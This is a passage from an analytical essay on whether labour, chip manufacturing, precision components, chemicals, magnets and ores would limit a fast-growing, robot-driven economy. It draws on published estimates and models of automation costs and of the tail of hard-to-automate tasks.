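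Much of this work is difficult for today's robots. An industrial robot usually stands still while identical workpieces reach it in the same position, but on a building site the machine has to travel to the workpiece, and the surroundings change every day. Shipbuilding has a similar problem. Shipyards use AI-guided welding robots for a few narrow tasks, but people do most of the welding inside hulls, where spaces are cramped and shapes vary. Binder expects self-driving excavators and cranes to take over much of the heavy work in a machine economy. Digging and lifting are probably easier to automate than pulling cable through a half-finished plant, because they involve fewer kinds of motion and need less precision.

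By a rough calculation, fast growth could require tens of millions of construction workers. In the fastest-growing economy that Binder derives from the US tables, construction makes up about 20 percent of output. If total output were the same as that of all US industries today, $41 trillion, and construction needed 4.8 direct jobs per $1 million of its output, it would employ 39 million people, nearly a quarter of everyone now employed (own calculation). After output doubled twice, it would need about 157 million, almost the whole American workforce. If machines did 95 percent of the work, construction would need 2 million people at the start and 8 million after two doublings, the latter being roughly today's construction workforce. The estimate assumes that building factories takes as much labour per dollar as the present mix of buildings, but it may take more or less.

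The transition could raise demand for human workers before lowering it. Binder predicts that investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, and that more people might work in factories while the boom lasted. For comparison, South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13 percent a year at the height of its boom, when people did nearly all of the building. That is fast enough to double the stock every five to six years.

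Building a factory faster doesn't reduce the hours of human labour it needs. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* reports that Tesla's factory in Shanghai took 168 days to build, while most factories take one to two years, and suggests that robot crews working around the clock could finish in three to six months. But if a building needs 1,000 worker-years of human labour, finishing it in six months requires 2,000 people instead of 1,000 for a year. A shorter schedule speeds up growth only if enough workers are available at once.

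Once the building is up, people install the machines, connect them to power and control systems, align them, run trial batches and find out why the first products fail. The official tables don't list this work separately because it is spread over engineering firms (which employ 1.2 million people in all), electrical contractors, machinery makers who send their own technicians, and the new factory's staff.

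The best available evidence on start-up labour concerns single robots. Policy Gradients notes that installation and set-up account for most of the cost of putting an industrial robot to work, because engineers have to arrange the line so that every workpiece arrives in the same place and at the same angle. Since the robot is less than half of the cost, halving its price would cut the total by less than a quarter. A robot that could find a misplaced workpiece might save more, even at a higher price. Copying a whole factory should also reduce set-up work, because the tenth plant can reuse the first plant's programs and drawings, though someone still has to install and test its cables and machines.

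Repair work grows with the number of machines in use and the hours they run. US firms that repair commercial and industrial machinery employed 249,000 people in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects that number to rise by 12 percent by 2035, compared with 0.6 percent for manufacturing employment. The total number of repairers is higher, because a mechanic on a steel mill's payroll counts as a steelworker.

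A large fleet of robots needs a lot of human repair work even if each robot is reliable. If a robot runs 8,000 hours a year and needs one hour of human repair for every 200 hours it runs, it needs 40 hours of repair a year. Five million such robots would need 100,000 full-time repair workers.

Growth estimates assume that plants run around the clock, which would also increase repairs. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* calculates that if wear rises in proportion to output, the maximum growth rate falls by only 2.5 percentage points in emergency operation and 9 points in non-stop operation. That calculation assumes machines do the repairs. If people do them, a plant that goes from 40 to 168 hours a week could need about four times as many repair hours.

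Human repairers also slow the machines around them. US safety guidelines call for barriers around industrial robots, lower speeds near people, and cutting the power during maintenance. A factory can therefore lose much more than ten minutes of production to a ten-minute repair.

### What the accounts hide

The number of jobs per $1 million depends on prices and wages as well as on the amount of work. If a bearing maker halved its prices but kept the same staff and output, its jobs per dollar would double, even though each bearing would take as long to make as before. Specialists cost more per hour than warehouse workers, so a dollar spent on specialists buys fewer hours of work. Hours per robot or per tonne would be a better measure for a labour ceiling, but the official tables are in dollars.

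Domestic tables also leave out work done abroad. According to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich market economies, only 62 to 65 percent of the value added in its members' manufacturing was domestic, on average, in 2023–24. The foreign share can account for most of the labour. Suppose $640,000 of a $1 million product is added domestically, at $100,000 per worker, and $360,000 is added in countries where each worker adds $25,000. The product then takes 6.4 workers at home and 14.4 abroad, and a domestic table would include less than a third of these workers.

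*Measuring employment in global value chains by workforce characteristics* describes an OECD database that tries to fill this gap. It covers 43 countries and traces jobs through international supply chains by occupation, education and age. Such data could help separate office work, which AI may take over early, from manual work. An older OECD study, *Global value chains and trade in value-added*, found that most of the jobs embodied in exports were in services, whatever the industry, and that employment had shifted from core manufacturing towards research, distribution, logistics and sales.

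Some of this service work would disappear along with the workers it serves. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* gives the example of a mining company that buys lunches, office space, driver's cabs for its trucks and payroll software only because it employs people. The labour behind those purchases counts as embodied in the ore. Automating the mine would therefore remove more labour than the mine's own staff provide, so the ceiling would rise further than if only the miners' labour were counted. This partly offsets the missing foreign labour, but nobody has measured either effect for a robot supply chain.

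Averages are even less informative about which tasks are hard to automate. The ten jobs behind $1 million of construction include bookkeepers and estimators as well as electricians. A low figure may also be misleading, because the jobs in a steel mill are those left after a century of mechanisation and could be harder to automate than most jobs in a machine shop. To estimate the residual share *f*, an analyst would have to list the tasks in each industry, judge which of them machines could do, and weight the rest by the hours they take along the whole chain.

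### How much of a machine's cost is labour?

Some people who expect fast growth argue that capital goods are expensive mainly because of the labour in them. In the forum essay *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, an engineer who builds AI systems makes this case by tracing the cost of equipment back, step by step, to labour, energy and natural resources, with skilled labour a major or even dominant part. The engineer argues that if human-level skilled labour were free, the capital stock could grow at an unprecedented rate.

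Counting wages throughout the supply chain raises labour's share of a machine's price. Suppose a machine sells for $100, of which $30 pays wages, $20 goes to the owners of the firm's capital and $50 pays suppliers. If every supplier divides its income in the same way, wages add up to 30 + 15 + 7.5 and so on, or $60 in all, twice the direct wage bill. The other $40 goes to owners, however far back one traces the chain, because every supplier has capital that must earn a return.

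The job figures imply a similar share. At $70,000 each, the workers in the 8.4 jobs behind $1 million of new factory capacity would earn about $590,000, or 59 percent of the cost. The share is about 50 percent for industrial machinery and 36 percent for cars (own calculations). These estimates are crude because they combine older job figures with a recent wage and ignore foreign workers. Davidson and Hadshar's "very roughly half" is in the same range. Labour is probably the largest single component of the cost of capital goods, but the evidence does not support the claim that it makes up nearly all of that cost.

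Labour's share of the cost also doesn't determine how fast machines can multiply. If wages make up half the cost of a factory, free labour could halve its price, but the steel would still have to pass through furnaces and the parts through machine tools. When a system still needs people, the hours of labour required matter more than their cost, because the number of workers is limited however high wages are.

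The essay's MRI example suggests a distinction between design work, which is done once, and work repeated for every machine. An MRI scanner can cost more than $1 million, largely because its superconducting magnet requires specialised equipment that manufacturers build in small numbers. The engineer got this breakdown from OpenAI's o3 model and does not trust its details, but it is plausible that designing such equipment takes a lot of skilled work and that few buyers share the cost. If the design takes 500,000 hours, each machine carries 5,000 hours of design work when the maker sells 100 machines, but only 50 when it sells 10,000. Growth reduces these hours per machine without any automation, so they hardly affect the labour ceiling. Wiring, installation and repair take nearly as many hours for the ten-thousandth machine as for the hundredth unless someone automates them or redesigns the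 machine.

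## Chips, precision parts, chemicals and ores

Some inputs would stay scarce for years even if a self-replicating system had all the workers it needed. A chip plant may have to wait for a machine that only one company makes, and a magnet maker may have to wait for a metal that few plants outside China can refine. Labour limits the supply of some of these inputs, but long lead times, unwritten know-how, purity requirements and geology also matter. Manufacturers can often switch to a substitute, usually with some penalty in weight, energy or performance.

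### From an order to a working chip plant

A chip plant, or fab, prints circuits on silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns require an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States, each machine weighs 180 tons, costs about $300 million and arrives 12 to 18 months after the order. Assembly takes four or five months, or seven to nine including installation at the fab.

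The fab itself costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Its owner can order machines during construction, so the waits for the building and the machines overlap. Engineers then have to raise the yield, the share of chips that work, which has historically taken one to two years at the leading edge. A wafer goes through thousands of steps over several months, and a change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350. Engineers run wafers, find out why chips fail, adjust the process and run more wafers. AI could speed up the analysis, but engineers would still have to wait for the wafers. A leading-edge fab needs roughly three to six years from the start of construction to a good yield. A fab that copies a proven process should need less.

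The manual work in an operating fab is mostly maintenance and repair. Forecasters expect a shortage of about 90,000 technicians in the United States. The engineer doesn't consider this a serious constraint, because entry-level courses last 8 to 10 weeks and a full qualification takes two years.

The labour shortage is worse in construction. The United States and Europe have not built fabs on the present scale for decades, so few of their electricians and pipefitters have done this work before. McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity—but barriers to scale remain* finds that inexperienced crews make projects slower and more expensive. American construction tradespeople also cost four or five times as much per hour as Asian ones. Robots that could do skilled construction work would reduce this delay, but not the wait for lithography machines.

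ASML is expanding quickly by the standards of heavy industry. In its second-quarter results, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 standard EUV machines. It plans to add 30 percent for 2027 and is considering another 30 percent for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110. Its chief executive told investors that shipments in 2026 would be more than 50 percent higher than the year before. Customers still want more machines. Lapedus (2026), in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, quotes an analyst's estimate that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could get 38 in 2027 but needs about 45.

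Growth of 30 percent a year doubles ASML's output in a little over two and a half years. To double it every year, the company would have to ship about 260 machines in 2028. The Samsung engineer doubts that AI could cause such a jump. Even if AI did all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoids were available, the engineer would expect the output of leading-edge chips to grow by 17 to 18 percent a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14. This estimate is a guess based on experience, and the engineer would reconsider if ASML went from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, which is well above the company's present plans.

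### Would older chips do?

Robots don't need the newest chips for everything. McKinsey finds that most humanoid makers buy ready-made AI modules for perception, and use automotive microcontrollers and industrial servo controllers to move the joints. It attributes the difficulty of robot control to combining these parts into a certified system that can coordinate 20 to 40 actuators, often thousands of times a second, rather than to a shortage of components.

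The AI that directs the robots needs much more computing. At Binder's rates of 130 workers per data-centre server and four workers per robot, one server with eight AI chips can direct about 32 robots, so 10 million robots need about 2.5 million chips. If the AI needed a hundred times as much computing, which is within the range of uncertainty, the same robots would need 250 million chips.

Older types of lithography machine, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, can partly substitute for EUV machines. ASML can make about 130 of the most advanced DUV machines in 2026, twice its EUV capacity. Chipmakers can print finer patterns with them by splitting one layer into several rounds of printing and etching. This takes longer and requires more etching equipment, which Deloitte warns could itself become a chokepoint.

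The other option is to accept older, coarser chips, which need more silicon and electricity for the same computing. In Binder's model a server draws about 12 kilowatts, or 0.37 kilowatts for each robot it directs, and the robot's body draws another kilowatt. If older chips used five times as much electricity for the same work, the total would rise from about 1.4 to 2.8 kilowatts per robot. This would be a serious burden on an economy whose electricity supply expands slowly, but it would not stop growth. A robot industry could also keep the best chips for data centres and use older ones everywhere else.

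### Can the industry build ahead?

A commenter on Binder's growth estimates argues that doubling cutting-edge chip production every year could be the main obstacle to doubling all physical capital. Binder (posting as djbinder) replies that his estimate is for an economy already organised for fast growth, not for today's. He argues that chip plants would be a small part of that economy's capital, and that builders could compensate for long lead times by making the industry larger.

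A simple calculation supports him. Suppose the economy doubles every year and a fab takes three years to come into full production. The economy will need eight times as much chip capacity in three years, so the capacity under construction has to be seven times the capacity in operation. If working fabs make up 1 percent of the economy's capital, the unfinished ones add at most 7 percent to the total. Tying up that capital would slow growth from 70 percent a year to about 65 percent.

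The argument weakens as lead times get longer. With a six-year lead time, the capacity under construction would have to be 63 times the capacity in operation, and even a small industry would tie up a large part of the economy's capital. *The AI Industrial Explosion* makes the general point that delays matter more at higher growth rates.

Binder's critic answers that everything depends on whether huge spending can speed up a very complex industry with long lead times. Chips also might not become the bottleneck until the fourth doubling. Another reader suggests that EUV lithography could be hard to expand quickly, while production of older kinds of chip would be much easier to expand.

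The calculation above assumes that builders can get everything a fab needs if they order early enough. But seven unfinished fabs for every working one would need a matching number of lithography machines, and ASML's suppliers of lenses, mirrors and lasers would have to expand first. Some of these suppliers also rely on slow precision processes, such as grinding optics. Each layer of suppliers lengthens the wait unless all the layers start expanding at the same time.

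Building ahead also requires investors to believe in the growth before it happens. According to ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, chipmakers must already commit tens of billions of dollars to a fab years before they can be sure of demand. Some customers do plan that far ahead, as ASML's chief executive reports many orders for 2028 and interest in 2029 and 2030. But ordering enough for an eightfold increase in three years would be much riskier. If investors waited until robots were visibly multiplying, the first few doublings would depend on fabs planned for slower growth.

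Binder acknowledges that he hasn't investigated chips in detail and that his tables may hide the problem by grouping chips into a larger industry. In his August essay, he claims that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, yet in his earlier tables the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18. He accepts that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could slow growth considerably, but he expects the slowdown to be brief because the cost of running AI keeps falling. Chips seem more likely to delay the early doublings than to limit growth permanently.

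### Gears, screws and sensors

Denain and Rivière calculated the limit of 500,000 humanoids a year by dividing the world's yearly output of each component by the number needed for one low- to mid-range humanoid. Makers produce about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and each robot needs six for joints that carry heavy loads, such as the thighs. They also produce about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, a type common in elbows, and each robot needs four. Each type would therefore run out at 500,000 robots.

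| Component | Humanoids a year that present output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Ball screws or lead screws | 2.5 million |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

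These figures assume that robot makers get the whole supply, so the practical limits are lower. Switching between types of reducer would help only a little. Even if any reducer could go into any joint, the 17 million that the world makes each year would equip about 770,000 humanoids. If most makers copied the complex hands of Tesla's Optimus, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers, and existing suppliers may not be able to make enough of the very small ones that fingers require.

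Still, the limit is about 30 times the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, and Denain and Rivière expect it to rise. Reducers need precise machining but no clean rooms. Chinese manufacturers are expanding aggressively, accept low margins, and can improve designs quickly because their suppliers and customers are often nearby. Based on existing plans, Denain and Rivière think it reasonable to expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand surged, they think output could rise 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. These estimates assume human managers and workers, so output could grow even faster if robots helped build gear plants.

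McKinsey's account suggests that present output is a poor guide to how much the industry could make. Suppliers sell too few humanoid parts to justify large production lines, and without those lines prices stay high. A large, predictable order could break this cycle. The supply of reducers is therefore limited partly by low past demand, and not only by how hard they are to make.

Quadrupling the present supply of reducers would provide enough for 2 million humanoids a year, but the present supplies of torque sensors, encoders and roller screws would each support fewer. Denain and Rivière warn that their figures for these parts are probably too low, because little production data is public. McKinsey is more worried about roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong straight push. Few companies make them, lead times are long and there are few alternatives. Ball screws are much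 more common but less suited to very high loads, so using them might mean a larger mechanism or a weaker robot.

Force sensors are one of the clearer cases of a labour gap. Their makers have automated little of the production, and each sensor needs careful calibration. More machining capacity would not raise output much unless the makers also added calibration equipment and people or machines to operate it.

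Robot makers can also design around scarce parts. Denain and Rivière point out that the company Physical Intelligence has achieved precise work with simple grippers by using better software. Such a robot can do many warehouse and light manufacturing jobs but would struggle with tasks that need several fingers. A larger motor can drive a joint with little or no gearing, but the other joints have to carry the added weight, which matters less in machines that stay in one place.

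### Gases and other pure chemicals

Chip plants use small amounts of many chemicals that are hard to make. Deloitte's list of possible chokepoints includes specialty gases such as silane and fluorine compounds, and the elements gallium, germanium and antimony. Silane supplies silicon for thin layers on the wafer, while fluorine compounds etch patterns and clean equipment. A chip plant cannot run without these chemicals, even though they would count for very little in a measure of closure by mass.

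The main difficulty with the gases is purity. Suppose a self-replicating system can make a gas that is 99.9 percent pure, but its chip plant needs 99.9999 percent. The chemical plant has to remove all but a thousandth of the remaining impurities. It needs extra purification equipment, containers that don't contaminate the gas, and instruments that can detect the remaining traces. Some of those instruments contain advanced chips, so this part of the supply chain also has loops.

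A fab could use lower-purity chemicals and accept more defects. If the yield fell from 90 to 60 percent, it would have to process 50 percent more wafers to get the same number of working chips. Older chips have another advantage for a system that has to make its own, because their coarser circuits generally tolerate more contamination.

Gallium and germanium are scarce mainly because they are by-products. Most gallium comes from refining aluminium ore, and much germanium comes from refining zinc. A growing machine economy that refined far more aluminium could also get more gallium, provided it built the equipment to recover it.

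Denain and Rivière report that the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War, with massive government funding and wartime urgency. Once the expansion began, output grew more than fourfold a year. Chemical production can therefore grow very fast once the process works and money is plentiful. But the programme could draw on a large existing chemical industry, and rubber doesn't have to be nearly as pure as the gases used to make chips.

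### Magnets and export controls

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare-earth metals and for magnets that contain them. The controls affected robot makers even though magnets are only one part of an actuator. McKinsey reports that changes in export licensing have made the magnet supply volatile, and that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said publicly that magnet shortages affected production of its Optimus robot.

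A manufacturer can respond to such a cut-off by using up its stocks, finding another supplier or redesigning its motors. Stocks run out sooner when production is growing. A stockpile that would last a year at the current rate of use lasts about nine months if output doubles every year.

Finding a supplier of rare earths outside China is hard mainly because other countries lack processing plants. Ore is less of a constraint, since world reserves would last more than 230 years at present rates of extraction, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. To make its own magnets, a system outside China would mostly have to build separation plants and develop the expertise to run them.

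Geology matters for dysprosium, which makes up 2 to 4 percent of magnets designed for high temperatures. It comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Rare-earth metals occur together in fixed proportions, so miners have to process 50 to 100 kilograms of them to get one kilogram of dysprosium. A one-kilogram magnet with 3 percent dysprosium requires 1.5 to 3 kilograms of processed rare earths for the dysprosium alone. Today miners would struggle to sell the unwanted metals. Binder expects a machine economy to extract them anyway and store or discard whatever it could not use. Magnets would then be more expensive but still obtainable.

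The usual substitutes for rare-earth magnets are ferrite magnets, which are much weaker, and motors without permanent magnets, which also perform worse. This matters most in a robot's arms and legs, where each joint has to move the motors further along the limb. It matters much less in pumps, conveyors and machine tools, which don't have to lift their own motors. Manufacturers could therefore save rare-earth magnets for the machines that most need them, if they had time to redesign the rest.

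Replacing one country's suppliers with another's also costs money. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that building a common type of robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much in the United States as in China. Even components labelled as American rely heavily on Chinese parts and materials. The Chinese company Unitree makes a small humanoid, the G1, with no American components. China's robot industry is therefore probably much closer to self-sufficiency than America's, although China depends on foreign suppliers for some equipment for making advanced chips.

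### Ores and fuels

As miners use up the best deposits, they have to process more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder assumes that the equipment they need per tonne rises in proportion, so halving the metal content of the ore doubles it. Copper ore now contains about 0.5 percent copper. Because nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, doubling the world's equipment would require miners to extract roughly as much again as they have in all of history. The marginal ore would then contain about 0.37 percent copper, and mining a tonne of copper would take 1.4 times as much equipment as today. *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats this exercise for other metals:

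| Metal | Equipment per tonne, economy 2× today's | 5× | 10× | Alternative and its drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | None needed |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | None needed |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | None needed |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | Aluminium; conductors 1.6 times as thick in cross-section |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Deep-sea deposits; no commercial mining yet |
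| Cobalt | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Cobalt-free batteries; less energy per kilogram |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Ferrite magnets; a tenth of the magnetic energy |
| Iridium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Alkaline equipment for making hydrogen; usually bulkier |

To estimate the effect on growth, Binder raises the capital needs of the mining industries in his US tables. He considers a two- to threefold increase realistic for copper, nickel, lead and zinc over the first several doublings, and about 1.5-fold for iron and other ores. Together, these increases reduce growth from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Even a 20-fold increase for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would leave growth at 0.75. The effect is small because mining is only about 1 percent of output, so its capital needs can rise greatly without taking up much of the economy's capital.

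This result is convincing for iron, which a growing machine economy would need in the largest amounts. It is less convincing for copper, because the estimates stop at an economy ten times the present size, which would take about four years to reach at Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year. By then, the marginal copper ore would contain only about 0.15 percent copper. Below roughly 0.1 percent, most copper is trapped inside ordinary rock minerals instead of forming separate grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder acknowledges that his smooth extrapolation probably breaks down near this point.

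Replacing copper with aluminium would limit the effect of a copper shortage. Aluminium makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust, and smelting a tonne of it takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. Aluminium conductors weigh half as much as the copper ones they replace, so replacing a tonne of copper in wiring would take about 7.5 megawatt-hours. The economy could keep growing, though it would need larger motors and more power.

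Time is a more serious objection than cost. Binder's calculation assumes that mines cost more than other structures but have the same average construction delay, six months. New mines often take a decade or more to open, because companies have to find the deposit, test it and get permission to dig before they start building. Robots could shorten the construction and perhaps the exploration, but permits and disputes over land depend on people. A smaller weakness is that Binder applies the two- to threefold increase to lead and zinc without estimating them separately. However, his figures also leave out better mining technology and most substitution, both of which would make metals cheaper.

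Oil is the resource most likely to run short. The world has extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion remain recoverable. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital stock with present methods would use 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, and expanding it fivefold would use 2.5 to 3.5 trillion. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 a year. Replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power, at the costs he projects for 2030, would reduce it to 0.50.

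Electricity cannot replace oil as a raw material for plastics and lubricants. Chemical plants can use natural gas or coal instead, and companies already make liquid fuels from both, though the process needs more equipment than refining crude oil. Binder estimates that natural gas would begin to run short only when the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last through any plausible expansion, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

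## Rare tasks and the rising cost of the last percent

Engineers automating a factory begin with tasks that come up often and hardly vary, such as spot welds on a car body. Automating each later task saves fewer hours, and many of these tasks are also harder for machines. The share of work left to people therefore tends to fall quickly at first and slowly afterwards, even if the engineers put in the same effort every year.

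### A million kinds of task

Imagine a supply chain with a million types of task, from driving a standard screw to freeing one model of conveyor after one kind of jam. Each takes the same time, and frequency falls as one over rank: the second most common type comes up half as often as the first, and the thousandth comes up a thousandth as often. Words in a long text roughly follow this pattern, which is known as Zipf's law. The most common *n* types then cover a share of the work equal to

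(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000)

The bottom line adds up to about 14.4.

| Most common types automated | Share of the work covered | Types automated per extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 19 |
| 10,000 | 68% | 560 |
| 100,000 | 84% | 5,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 56,000 |

Each tenfold increase in effort adds 16 percentage points. Covering 95 percent of the work takes 487,000 task types, and the last 1 percent is spread over 134,000.

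These figures depend heavily on the assumed pattern. If frequency fell as one over rank to the power 1.5, the 10,000 most common types would cover 99 percent of the work, and the rest would hardly matter. Determining which pattern is closer to reality would require counting tasks along a real supply chain.

Conventional automation costs more per use for rare tasks because each type of task has a fixed setup cost. Engineers have to choose or build a gripper, program the movement and test the result, which costs about the same whether the task comes up every minute or once a month. A person can usually learn a rare task from a short explanation.

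In a hypothetical industry, a million workers each earn $70,000 for 2,000 hours a year. The 10,000th most common type of task takes about 14,000 hours and costs nearly $490,000 a year. The 100,000th takes 1,400 hours and costs $49,000. If automating one type costs $250,000 and owners want their money back within two years, they will automate the 39,000 most common types. That covers 77 percent of the work and leaves 23 percent to people.

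A tenfold rise in wages would make another 350,000 types of task worth automating and bring coverage to 93 percent. A tenfold fall in the cost of automating a task would have the same effect. A tenfold increase in output would too, because every rare task would come up ten times as often.

Growth would therefore shorten the tail without any advance in technology. At ten times the original output, people would do less than 7 percent of the work, which would occupy about two-thirds of the original workforce. Their total hours would then start to fall, and at 26 times, all million types would be worth automating. On these assumptions the industry would never reach its labour ceiling.

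The assumptions are optimistic, though. Automating 350,000 more types of task would cost about $88 billion. If all of this were spent on engineers earning $70,000 a year, it would pay for 1.25 million years of work, so the industry would need AI to do most of the engineering. The calculation also assumes that rare tasks are no harder than common ones and that growth brings no new kinds of task, although new mines and machines would bring some.

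### When every step has to work

A process with many steps also needs very reliable machines. If a product takes 1,000 steps and failures are independent, a 99 percent success rate per step would give about one product in 23,000 with no failed steps. At 99.9 percent per step, 37 percent of products would have no failed steps, and at 99.99 percent, 90 percent would.

Real factories do better than this because people or machines catch mistakes. At 99.9 percent per step, a factory that finds errors only at the end must perform about 2,720 steps for each good product. If it inspects after every step and scraps faulty pieces immediately, it needs 1,720. If it can redo the failed step, it needs only 1,001. A worker who catches and corrects an error can therefore save far more than the few minutes it takes. If each product has one error on average and each correction takes five minutes, a plant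 that makes 100,000 products a year would need about four such workers, on site or remote.

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production on this idea. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned at a low temperature. In the model, each task has a quality *q*, the average share of the product's full value that survives the task. With *n* tasks, expected output is proportional to

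*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

A firm cannot make up for poor quality with quantity, for example by replacing one good chef with two mediocre ones.

Improving one task adds more value when the other tasks are done well. On a line of ten tasks where the other nine have a quality of 0.90, raising the tenth from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 3.5 percent of the product's full value. If the other nine have a quality of 0.99, the same improvement adds 8.2 percent. Kremer uses this to explain why firms match skilled workers with other skilled workers. As machines improve at everything else, a clumsy robot at the last manual station destroys more value, which is a reason both to keep a careful person there and to pay more for an excellent robot.

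Kremer also models tasks done in sequence. The most reliable workers then do the later stages, because a mistake there wastes more valuable inputs. This may be one reason car makers have automated welding much more fully than final assembly, although final assembly also involves more varied and flexible parts.

Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* extends the model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and can do them better. Suppose a technician splits an eight-hour shift equally among four tasks, including inspection. With two hours for inspection, the technician catches 90 percent of defects, and with eight hours, 99 percent. A camera that catches 95 percent would improve inspection at first, but would make it worse once machines had taken over the other three tasks. Automating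 the earlier tasks can therefore make the last human task harder to automate.

This effect would probably be weaker in an industry that is short of workers. A factory can use each freed hour either to take more care over its products or to make more of them. The labour ceilings calculated earlier assume that all the freed time goes into more output.

Automation also advances in jumps when tasks depend on each other. Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that automating one task changes the return from automating others, so firms may adopt several tools together. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result from the order of the steps. Automating a step is worth more if its neighbours can join the same automated block, and much of the gain arrives only when AI is good enough to run long blocks. A plant with one manual step in the middle still has to organise shifts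 and slow its robots near the worker, so automating that step could be worth much more than the hours it saves.

### The price of accuracy and the price of labour

AI systems generally get more accurate with more data and computing power, but each further gain costs more than the last. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model a firm that chooses how much accuracy to pay for. If people would cost *W* to do the whole task, the firm's total cost is

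*W*(1 − *δr*) + *κ*

Here *δ* is the fraction of the work that AI could in principle take over, *r* is the share of that work it saves at the chosen accuracy, and *κ* is the cost of building and running the system. Both *r* and *κ* rise with accuracy, but *κ* rises ever more steeply. The firm stops improving accuracy when a further gain would cost more than the labour it saves, which is often well before full automation.

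As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the cost of the AI system quadruples every time the share of work left to people halves. The lowest total in each column is in bold:

| Share left to people | Cost of the AI system | Total cost if people alone would cost $200,000 | If $1.6 million | If $12.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2,500 | $42,500 | $322,500 | $2.56 million |
| 10% | $10,000 | **$30,000** | $170,000 | $1.29 million |
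| 5% | $40,000 | $50,000 | **$120,000** | $680,000 |
| 2.5% | $160,000 | $165,000 | $200,000 | **$480,000** |
| 1.25% | $640,000 | $642,500 | $660,000 | $800,000 |

At a small scale, it is cheapest to leave a tenth of the work to people. Halving that share saves money only if the wage bill for having people do all the work would be eight times as large, either because wages rise or because more factories use the same system.

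Li and colleagues apply their model to 420 computer vision tasks in 263 occupations, using a survey of 3,778 experts to find out how accurate the work has to be. For individual firms, automation makes economic sense for about 11 percent of the wages paid for these tasks, and most of the savings come from partial automation. If every firm that does a task shares one system, the percentage rises substantially, and firms that adopt the system typically leave only a small part of the task to people.

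Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their model holds wages and output fixed, so this conclusion does not apply directly to a fast-growing machine industry. Their evidence also comes from visual classification tasks, and a robot that recognises a cable may still fail to plug it in.

The last tasks therefore stay manual in large part because human labour is cheap. In the 1980s the chief executive of General Motors (GM), Roger Smith, warned the car workers' union that every extra dollar of wages made a thousand more robots look practical, according to Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution*. The same reasoning applies if workers become scarce. In the example above, an industry that doubled its output with a fixed workforce would have to halve the share of work left to people,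 which is worthwhile only when the potential wage bill is eight times as large. Doubling output would double that bill, so wages would have to rise fourfold, unless AI systems became cheaper in the meantime. Scarcity would therefore reduce the share of work done by people, but the cost per unit would rise.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models how this process might unfold when work on a task generates data that make machines better at it. In this model, with a fixed stock of machines, automation can be rapid at first but always slows later. A "fat tail" of tasks stays with people because they remain cheaper than the machines that could do the work. The share of tasks left to people eventually falls as a power of time. If it fell in inverse proportion to time, for example, a share of 10 percent after one year would become 5 percent after two and 2.5 percent after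 four. The labour ceiling would then rise only in proportion to time, and output could not keep doubling every year.

The outcome is very different when the stock of machines can grow. More machines produce more data, which allow more tasks to be automated, and growth becomes explosive even if tasks substitute poorly for one another. That version is closer to a self-replicating industry, but it assumes that data never go out of date and that enough data will eventually make machines competitive at every task, which is much of what sceptics dispute.

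### What happened in the factories

GM had automated the most common kind of work long before its troubled projects of the 1980s. According to Assembly Magazine, GM's plant in Lordstown, Ohio, opened in 1970 with machines doing more than 90 percent of the body welding, compared with 20 to 40 percent at traditional plants. The spot welds were nearly identical, and each of the plant's 26 robots made about 20 of them per car on a line that could turn out more than 100 cars an hour.

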